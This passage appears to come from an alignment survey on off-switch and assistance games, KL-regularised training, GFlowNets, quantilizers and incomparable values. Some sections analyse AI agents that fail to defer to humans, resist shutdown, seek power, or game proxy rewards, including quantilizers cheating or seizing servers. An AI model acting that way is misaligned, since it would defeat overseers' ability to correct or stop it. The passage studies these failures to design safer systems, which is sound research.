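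Neth's error rate is the same whether Alice has much or little at stake. In the noise model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people err mostly when little is at stake. If b is 5, Alice misjudges a hotel worth 5 about 27% of the time but almost never misjudges one worth 45. Under the confident belief, she would then be wrong in about 6% of all cases, but asking would still be worth 40.2, slightly more than booking. So Rob's incentive to ask depends on which mistakes Alice makes as well as how many.

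Neth's other objection is that an AI agent might not value learning. People who care especially about worst cases sometimes have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead them, and designers may want AI agents to share that caution. Agents without precise probabilities can also prefer not to learn. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is so hard to compute that a real agent will at best approximate it, and if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. One such situation is enough to defeat a guarantee, but the argument doesn't establish how often they arise.

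Neth agrees that Rob can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably a mistake if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Russell's approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and the right prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) may be just as hard to specify. Neth illustrates the risk with Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers would go ahead without asking.

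Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty about the objective matched the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little, so designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Learning, private information and confident priors

The original off-switch game does not model how the robot learns about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) treated the human as a rational player with a random utility function, which made the robot's best action easy to calculate for any belief it might hold. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added a stage in which the human sends the robot a message about what she likes.

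In their example, she compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. From her choices, the robot estimates her utility for every recipe, along with its uncertainty. It can then try a new recipe, keep her usual one or let her decide. She has bounded rationality, so random noise affects her choices and she often confuses recipes that are almost equally good.

If the human never errs and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she sometimes errs, deferring can be optimal only if the robot is uncertain, and even then it depends on how noisy her choices are and how uncertain the robot is. If communicating reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a perfect human.

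Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, whereas robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. The researchers interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That is a strong reading, because a robot that cooks a new risotto without asking might still stop when told to.

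A robot may also have good reason not to defer if it knows something the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

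| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore a mistake here, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

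The assistant could solve this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an assistant defer less, and so can giving the user more information. This is a problem if an AI system knows far more than it can explain.

A robot with a confident prior about a person's goal can pursue the wrong one, even when the person makes no mistakes and the goal is the only thing hidden from the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot helps a person build one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs a block at the side next. Suppose the robot gives the other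 shape a probability of 30%, but the person wants that shape and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted an L would do that half the time, so the robot's probability for the other shape rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. An L is still more likely, so the robot puts a block on top and completes one. When the robot's prior for the other shape is below one third, the person has no move that prevents this.

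Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose their moves partly to show what they want. They prove that, in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning lets the robot identify a person's goal after a single move. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of specified utilities is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts correction, so deference doesn't have to come from uncertainty about what people want.

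### An assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in the video game Minecraft, where players make things out of blocks. A human and an assistant work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, but only the human can see the plan of the house. They gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

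Their program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. That method normally requires knowing the rewards and the position that follows each move. In the Minecraft game, the rewards depend on the hidden plan and the next position depends on what the human does. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate both from the two players' actions so far. For each location, the network estimates the probability of each block type in the finished house. It also predicts the human's next action, produces candidate moves for the assistant and estimates the total future reward.

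To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it tries a promising move, samples a human response from its predictions and scores the result by averaging over the possible goals. If it assigns a 70% probability to a stone block at some location, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it does better to wait and watch.

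Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards without this kind of planning. Each assistant worked with the same simulated human on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
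| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Most of its early moves were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best modified version did better partly because it received rewards only for its own actions. But with that change the task is no longer an assistance game, and an assistant could learn to stop the human from working so that it can do the work itself.

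In a separate test, removing the part of AssistanceZero's network that remembers earlier moves cut the assistant's share of the building work from 25% to about zero. This is good evidence that the assistant helped by learning the goal from the human's behaviour, not just by knowing what houses usually look like.

The choice of simulated human also mattered. Simulated humans that only maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted real moves poorly. Those that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that real people managed, and generally produced the best assistants.

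After a practice round, sixteen people each built the same house four times. They worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI that had learned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would break other misplaced blocks.

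The study tested how helpful the assistant was, and nobody tried to switch it off. It also didn't include an assistant trained with the full human-feedback process used for language models, a process Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to adapt to the game. The participants knew exactly what they wanted, because the game displayed the plan.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to train a language model this way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge wouldn't be fooled.

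Conversations rarely start with a fixed goal. A person might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only later that it can't contain dairy. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model to propose new sets of possible goals as the conversation proceeds, compare how likely they are, and drop the unlikely ones. In shopping, household and coding tasks, their system followed users' wishes better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) also assumes that users may still be working out what they want, and trains models with simulated users on writing and design tasks.

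*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic of the hotel example to language models without extra training. Its system, REVOIR, writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A system that tried only to reduce its uncertainty might ask about details that don't affect the task.

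In one test, an agent had to prepare meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct its answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt to this, and they generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

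REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only for the follow-up questions it makes possible. Its users were simulated, as in most of this research. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examined how much that matters by training assistants on whole conversations with different simulated users. These assistants consistently matched or beat one trained on single replies only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like, although one of the tests favoured single-reply training.

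## The case for spreading behaviour over many good options

An assistant that asks good questions still has to act on the answers, usually by picking the option with the highest expected reward. Some researchers would instead have the designer specify a target distribution, which gives every option a probability, and have the system match it. The system would choose good options often and bad ones rarely, but it would not have to always choose the same one. Its behaviour can be spread out in this way even if it has a single reward function and no uncertainty about it.

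### What a KL penalty aims for

Developers who train a language model with a KL penalty are already using a target distribution. Written out with natural logarithms, the penalised reward they maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)],

where x ranges over possible replies, r is the reward and π₀ is the reference policy. To find the best policy, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

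where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that r(x) equals β ln [π*(x) / π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

In the earlier example of the summary, an assistant that gives even odds to the two kinds of client has average rewards of 0.5 for a single line, 0.5 for a full page and 0.6 for a paragraph. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula gives these results:

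| β | Single line | Full page | Paragraph | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 0.536 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 21% | 58% | 0.558 |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.600 |

A KL penalty doesn't ensure variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) proved in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum is often not diverse at the settings developers commonly use. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an action's probability by 2.7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

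The reference policy matters as much as the reward. If the assistant initially sent paragraphs only 10% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other options, with β at 0.1 it would end up sending paragraphs 23% of the time, even though they have the highest reward. A reply that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

### Training as Bayesian inference

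In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, so exp(r(x)) is that probability. The reference policy gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum gives the replies' probabilities under π*, which are about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03.

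Here, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each reply, while the reward function stays fixed and known. This differs from an assistance game, where the probabilities are beliefs about goals and Bayes' rule updates the probability of each possible goal.

Korbak and colleagues prefer this reading because, without a penalty, the optimal model produces only the best reply, or several that tie for best. They call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it, such as repetitive or less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, because a collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem without the penalty. They also point to generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. They conclude that the penalised method works because it matches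 a distribution, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models.

This approach separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A designer who wants a model not to swear can take the reference policy, set the probability of every reply with a swear word to zero and scale up the rest. The designer can then reach this target by training the model further, or by discarding any reply that contains a swear word and generating another.

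The same policy maximises the penalised reward and minimises the divergence, so the mathematics can't determine which description is better. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their description offers little help with practical choices in training.

### Would a perfect reward still call for variety?

Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people wouldn't want a model that produced only one reply, even if that reply was the best and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

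The obvious objection to spreading behaviour is that any reply other than the best one would be worse. Someone who asks for the fastest train to Leeds doesn't want a slower one 20% of the time. In the summary example, the spread at β = 0.1 lowers expected reward by 0.042 compared with always sending a paragraph.

Korbak and colleagues concede there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks like translation and summarisation, but argue that a full distribution shows the model's uncertainty and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. For example, a model may answer a question better by sampling many answers and choosing the most common. But these are reasons for the system to keep a distribution internally, and it could still send the user only the best answer it finds.

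The case for spreading behaviour is more convincing when variety is valuable in itself. If a thousand people ask for a name for their café, a model that always suggests its favourite will give them all the same name. A reward function that scores each reply separately can't measure variety across replies. One that scored all the replies together could, and a system that maximised it would produce varied names without a target distribution. So the objection that a target distribution is unnecessary is right about a reward that covers everything people care about, including how replies fit together, but it is less relevant to a reward that scores each reply separately.

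### Rewards for randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy, H, to the expected reward. In a one-step problem with n actions, the KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is ln n − H, so an entropy bonus has the same effect as a penalty on that divergence. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability and favours the better ones.

An agent that spreads its behaviour over many good options gets less expected reward than one that always takes the best action, so its success in practice needs an explanation. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found the usual explanations for the success of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL), which trains such agents, unsatisfactory. Researchers often say that it helps agents explore, for example, but many of them switch off the randomness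 when they evaluate the trained agent. Eysenbach and Levine proved that MaxEnt RL solves certain problems in which the reward is unknown or an opponent can change it.

They illustrate the unknown reward with a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie and chooses jar i with the same probability π(i) each time. If the cookie is in jar i, this takes 1/π(i) attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts is

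Σ p(i) / π(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the cookie is in jar i. An agent that always looks left might never find it, so its expected number of attempts is infinite. Looking left 90% of the time takes 2 attempts on average, the same as choosing by a coin toss. The best policy makes π(i) proportional to √p(i). Here, that means looking left 75% of the time, which takes 1.6 attempts. A maximum-entropy agent with a reward of ½ ln p(i) follows exactly this policy, because exp(½ ln p) = √p.

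This result assumes that the agent can't learn from its failures. An agent with a memory would look left, then right, and would need only 1.1 attempts on average, with no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine compare the problem to a doctor who tries one treatment after another, but a doctor can remember which treatments failed. The result applies best when a policy must stay the same over many attempts.

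In their other problem, an opponent sets the rewards after seeing the agent's policy. Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The opponent picks a number q between 0 and 1 and changes the rewards to 2 − ln q and 1 − ln(1 − q). If the agent always takes the better action, the opponent sets q to 1 and the agent gets 2. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The opponent's best response is then to set q to 0.73, which makes both actions worth 2.31, so the agent gets more than 2.

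This opponent is unusual because it can only add bonuses. It harms the agent by keeping the bonus small for the actions the agent favours. The proof therefore covers only one family of changes to the reward. It doesn't cover other errors in the reward function or changes in how the environment responds to actions.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason to want variety. In drug discovery, laboratories can test many molecules in each round. The score that guides the search might come from a simulation of how well a molecule binds to a protein, which is only a proxy for later tests. If a batch is all near-copies of the top-scoring molecule and the proxy is wrong about that molecule, the whole batch may fail.

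Their method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, produces each molecule x with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′),

where the sum runs over all possible molecules. For rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the probabilities are 31%, 31% and 38%. Designers can make the system more selective by raising the rewards to a power. With a power of 10, the probabilities become 12%, 12% and 76%.

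The system builds a molecule piece by piece, and there are often several ways to build the same one. Suppose it adds two pieces, each of type a or type b, and their order makes no difference. The product aa has a reward of 1, ab has 6 and bb has 3, so the system should make ab 60% of the time. But it can make ab by adding either piece first. A method that treats these two routes as separate products will count ab twice and make it 75% of the time. In real chemistry this error can grow exponentially, because larger molecules can be built by far more routes.

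A GFlowNet avoids double counting by treating reward like water in a network of pipes. Every partly built molecule is a junction, and the flow into each junction s′ must equal the flow out:

Σ F(s → s′) = R(s′) + Σ F(s′ → s″).

The left sum covers every step that leads to s′, and the right sum covers every step that leaves it. R is zero for unfinished molecules, and nothing flows onward from finished ones. In the example, 10 units of flow leave the start: 4 go to a and 6 go to b. From a, 1 unit goes to aa and 3 go to ab. From b, 3 units go to ab and 3 go to bb. The system chooses each step with a probability proportional to its flow, so it makes ab with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

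Bengio and colleagues proved that balanced flows give the right probabilities. The proof works forward from the start. If the probability of reaching each earlier state is proportional to its flow, the same is true of the next state, because its flow is the sum of the flows arriving from earlier states. In practice, a neural network estimates the flows, and training reduces the mismatch between inflow and outflow. The network can learn from molecules that a different policy built, provided they cover enough of the possibilities.

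In one set of experiments, GFlowNets performed better and produced more varied results than the alternatives on an artificial task and a molecule design task. The alternatives included PPO and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that search by making repeated small random changes. Other researchers have applied GFlowNets to language models and to images, as in *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025).

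Proportional sampling is wasteful when mediocre options are very common. If one molecule has a reward of 100 and 10,000 others have a reward of 1, the system proposes the best one only about 1% of the time. Squaring the rewards raises this to 50%, but the designer has to know that the correction is needed.

The rule also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward, but it would change the 31%, 31% and 38% above to almost exactly a third each. The exponential rule for π* isn't affected by such shifts, but it does depend on the unit, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The expected-utility theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the unit, so with either rule the designer has to decide what the numbers mean.

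### Preferred outcomes and exploration

An entropy bonus makes an agent's actions more varied. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, studied agents that care about the distribution of their future observations instead. The designer specifies a "desire distribution" p̃(o), which gives the preferred probability of each observation o. If p(o) is the distribution the agent expects from its actions, it can use p̃ in either of two ways:

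- An evidence objective maximises the expected value of ln p̃(o).
- A divergence objective minimises D(p‖p̃).

Suppose the desire distribution gives coffee a probability of 70% and tea 30%. An agent with the evidence objective will always get coffee, because ln 0.7 is greater than ln 0.3. An agent with the divergence objective will get coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. The two objectives differ by an entropy term, since

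−D(p‖p̃) = E[ln p̃(o)] + H(p).

Millidge and colleagues argue that this entropy term is the source of curiosity. Suppose that what the agent observes depends on a hidden fact x, such as which of two boxes contains food. The divergence then splits into two parts:

D(p‖p̃) = E[D(p(o | x)‖p̃)] − I(o; x),

where the expectation is over x, and I(o; x) is the information gain, or how much the observation is expected to reveal about x. All else equal, the agent does better when its observations are more informative. An entropy bonus on actions leads only to random exploration, which Millidge and colleagues consider too slow when there are very many possible actions.

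The information term still doesn't guarantee useful exploration, because the total divergence depends only on how likely each observation is. Suppose the agent's goal is to see a red light and a blue light equally often. A sensor whose colour shows which box has the food scores no better than a light that changes colour at random. The sensor provides one bit of information, but the other part of the formula rises by one bit and cancels the benefit.

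Millidge and colleagues think their theory may explain a puzzling human habit called "probability matching". When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They win 82% of the time this way, but would win 90% if they always chose the better option. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities and rats almost always chose the better option. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the loss in more complex environments where payoffs change.

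Defenders of expected utility can object that a divergence agent is open to exploitation. If it wants coffee and tea equally often, it prefers a coin toss between them to having either for certain, whereas the expected-utility theorem requires a gamble to be no better than its best prize. An agent holding coffee might pay a cent for the coin toss. Once the coin lands, the agent again has one drink for certain and might pay for another toss. It can avoid this by counting its earlier drinks and judging the whole sequence, but then it needs a memory and a rule for how far back to look.

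### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the damage from a utility function that leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

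If γ(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given action, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose one action in a million under the base distribution is harmful. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a harmful action in each decision. If a harmful action had the highest utility, a maximiser would choose it every time. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, or why, for the bound to hold.

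Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. A rule must keep every action's probability at or below γ(a)/q, because exceeding that for any action would break the guarantee if all the cost came from that action. Within these limits, a rule does best by giving the highest-utility action its full allowance, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

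A KL penalty also keeps a system near its starting point, but it limits the average departure and doesn't cap how much more likely any single action can become. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a family of penalties that includes KL divergence, which leads to the exponential formula for π*. At one extreme of the family, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, and the best policy is a quantilizer.

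The exponential formula can lead to harmful actions far more often than a quantilizer does. Suppose the harmful one-in-a-million action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. A system using the exponential formula takes the harmful action 2% of the time if β is 0.1 and 99.8% if β is 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 0.01% of the time.

As a simple approximation to a quantilizer, *explained simply quantilizers* recommends sampling N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. With N = 100, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It is less clear how to train a model to act as a quantilizer without this sampling, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls quantilizer training an open problem.

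### When the guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the guarantee assumes. In Carey's model, an agent's true performance is the explicit reward the designer wrote plus a hidden reward for everything the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden reward can never be positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q.

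Suppose k is 0.1, and the average explicit reward is 5 for all the demonstrations, 9 for the top tenth and 10 for the top hundredth. The guaranteed performance is 4.9 for imitation, 8 for the top tenth (q = 0.1) and 0 for the top hundredth (q = 0.01). Selecting more strictly helps at first, but eventually the possible hidden loss outweighs the gain.

The guarantee can fail if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits. If half of people's actions have a hidden reward of +100 and half have −100, the average is zero and the demonstrations seem harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proved that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

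Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with bad proxy rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In a pinball game, a player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximised the proxy did poorly on the real aim in all three games, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two games. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, where the theory gives no guarantee. The experiments support using human behaviour as a restraint more than they support quantilizers as a way of improving on it.

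MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another problem. If an agent uses q = 0.1 separately for each of ten decisions, it can make a particular sequence of choices up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. That sequence could be a harmful plan in which each step looks ordinary. The agent could avoid this by applying q once to complete plans, but then it would have to evaluate them in advance.

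The most serious objection is that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour isn't always a safe base. If 1% of traders' decisions involve cheating, and cheating earns the most, a quantilizer that uses those decisions as its base, with q = 0.01, will cheat every time.

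The cap also applies to good actions. If a human would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10 million. It could find the cure reliably only if q were about one in a billion, and the cap would then offer no protection against a harm that a human would cause once in a million attempts. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people already do fairly well.

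*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* argues that putting a probability distribution over utility functions still leaves the problem of specifying that distribution correctly. A quantilizer has the same problem with its base distribution. It may still be an improvement, because designers can record how people behave but have no comparable record of the right probabilities for utility functions.

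### Power-seeking without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that agents following many rules other than maximising also tend to resist shutdown or acquire resources they don't need. In its main example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

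A maximiser survives in four of the six cases, because there are two fruits and only one way to die. An agent that chooses with exponential probabilities survives more than 99% of the time in those same four cases. An agent that picks at random from outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two cases and half the time in the other four. Even an agent that minimises utility survives in four of the six.

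Survival leaves more outcomes open, so more of the possible utility functions favour it. Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for a wide range of decision rules, including quantilizing and taking the best of several random options. Under all of these rules, a change in utilities can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect. For example, a program that can't find its way out of the first room in a video game will stay there whatever its reward function is, but a better one will leave if the reward is elsewhere.

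These results come from counting possible utility functions, but developers don't choose utility functions at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their theory doesn't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They also say the results are not concerning if the AI's goals match human interests, and don't apply if its decisions can't be redirected.

Their result for quantilizers also assumes a uniform base distribution, whereas Taylor's safety argument relies on one in which dangerous actions are rare. If a person in the agent's position would seize control of a company's servers once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000, whatever its utility function. Choosing randomly among high-scoring actions provides little protection without such a base distribution.

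Some methods for spreading behaviour could make an agent more likely to seek power. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes divergence objectives as implicitly encouraging agents to keep all future options open. An agent that wants varied observations has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would observe nothing afterwards. A designer could include shutdown in the desire distribution, but the agent would then have a reason to get itself switched off about as often as the distribution specified.

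## The case for several values that are never merged

Quantilizers and GFlowNets spread their behaviour across options, but they still score every option on one scale. Other researchers doubt that such a scale always exists. They think a system could know every relevant fact about two options and still be unable to rank them, because the options serve different values and nothing determines how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other. More evidence wouldn't help such a system, though it would help one that is unsure which objective is right.

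### Incomparable options are not tied

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option would break a tie, but it may leave this kind of gap in place. The hospital program in the opening section scores the current timetable 5 on waiting times and 3 on nurses' rest, and the proposed one 3 and 5. Suppose a manager improves the current timetable to 5.1 and 3. The program ranks the improved timetable above the old one, but it still can't rank it against the proposed one because it has no rate of exchange between waiting times and rest.

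People's choices can work the same way. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably still be torn if a law firm raises its salary offer by $100.

Indifference is transitive, so it can't produce this pattern. An agent indifferent between the proposed timetable and each version of the current one would also have to be indifferent between those two versions. The program's preferences violate completeness, one of the axioms of the expected-utility theorem, so no single utility function represents them.

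### Four populations in a loop

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that high-stakes systems should not have a single objective function. The argument starts from population ethics, which asks how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain plausible conditions together. One of these theorems, by Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations, where a welfare of 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living.

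| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at welfare 100 |
| Q | 1 million at 101 and 199 million at 1 |
| R | 200 million at 2 |
| S | 200 million at 3 |

The theorem has four conditions:

- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse. So Q is at least as good as P.
- Inequality aversion: if the badly off group is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, at a welfare level between the two groups, is at least as good. So R is at least as good as Q. (If 199 million is too few, a larger number will do.)
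- Egalitarian dominance: if two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. So S is better than R.
- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If P is such a population, P is at least as good as S.

Together, these imply that P is better than itself. Any objective function that ranks all four populations must therefore break at least one condition. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

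Eckersley instead proposes turning such impossibility theorems into "uncertainty theorems", in either of two ways. One is to use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of populations incomparable. Eckersley proved that at least two conditions must then be left open. If only the quality condition were open, the other three conditions would rank S above P by transitivity, so the pair would be comparable. A partial ranking can avoid the contradiction by, for example, leaving P incomparable with the other three populations, which leaves both the quality condition and dominance addition open.

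The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. For a loop with n + 1 steps, Eckersley proved that

highest probability of violating a condition ≥ 1 / (n + 1).

Every complete ranking breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With four steps, at least one condition has a 25% or higher chance of being violated, whatever probabilities the designer chooses.

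Of these two proposals, the partial ranking represents several values, while the distribution over complete rankings represents uncertainty about which ranking is right. Eckersley notes that one can justify the distribution by supposing that a correct ranking exists but nobody knows it.

A defender of single objectives can answer that a designer should give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that S is better than P, a result known as the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. But a partial ranking doesn't satisfy all the conditions either, and the system still has to act when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

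Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved this, and it may be wrong because money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. An agent that accepts only changes that serve all its values might still want to take them from others.

### Choosing a lifespan by chance

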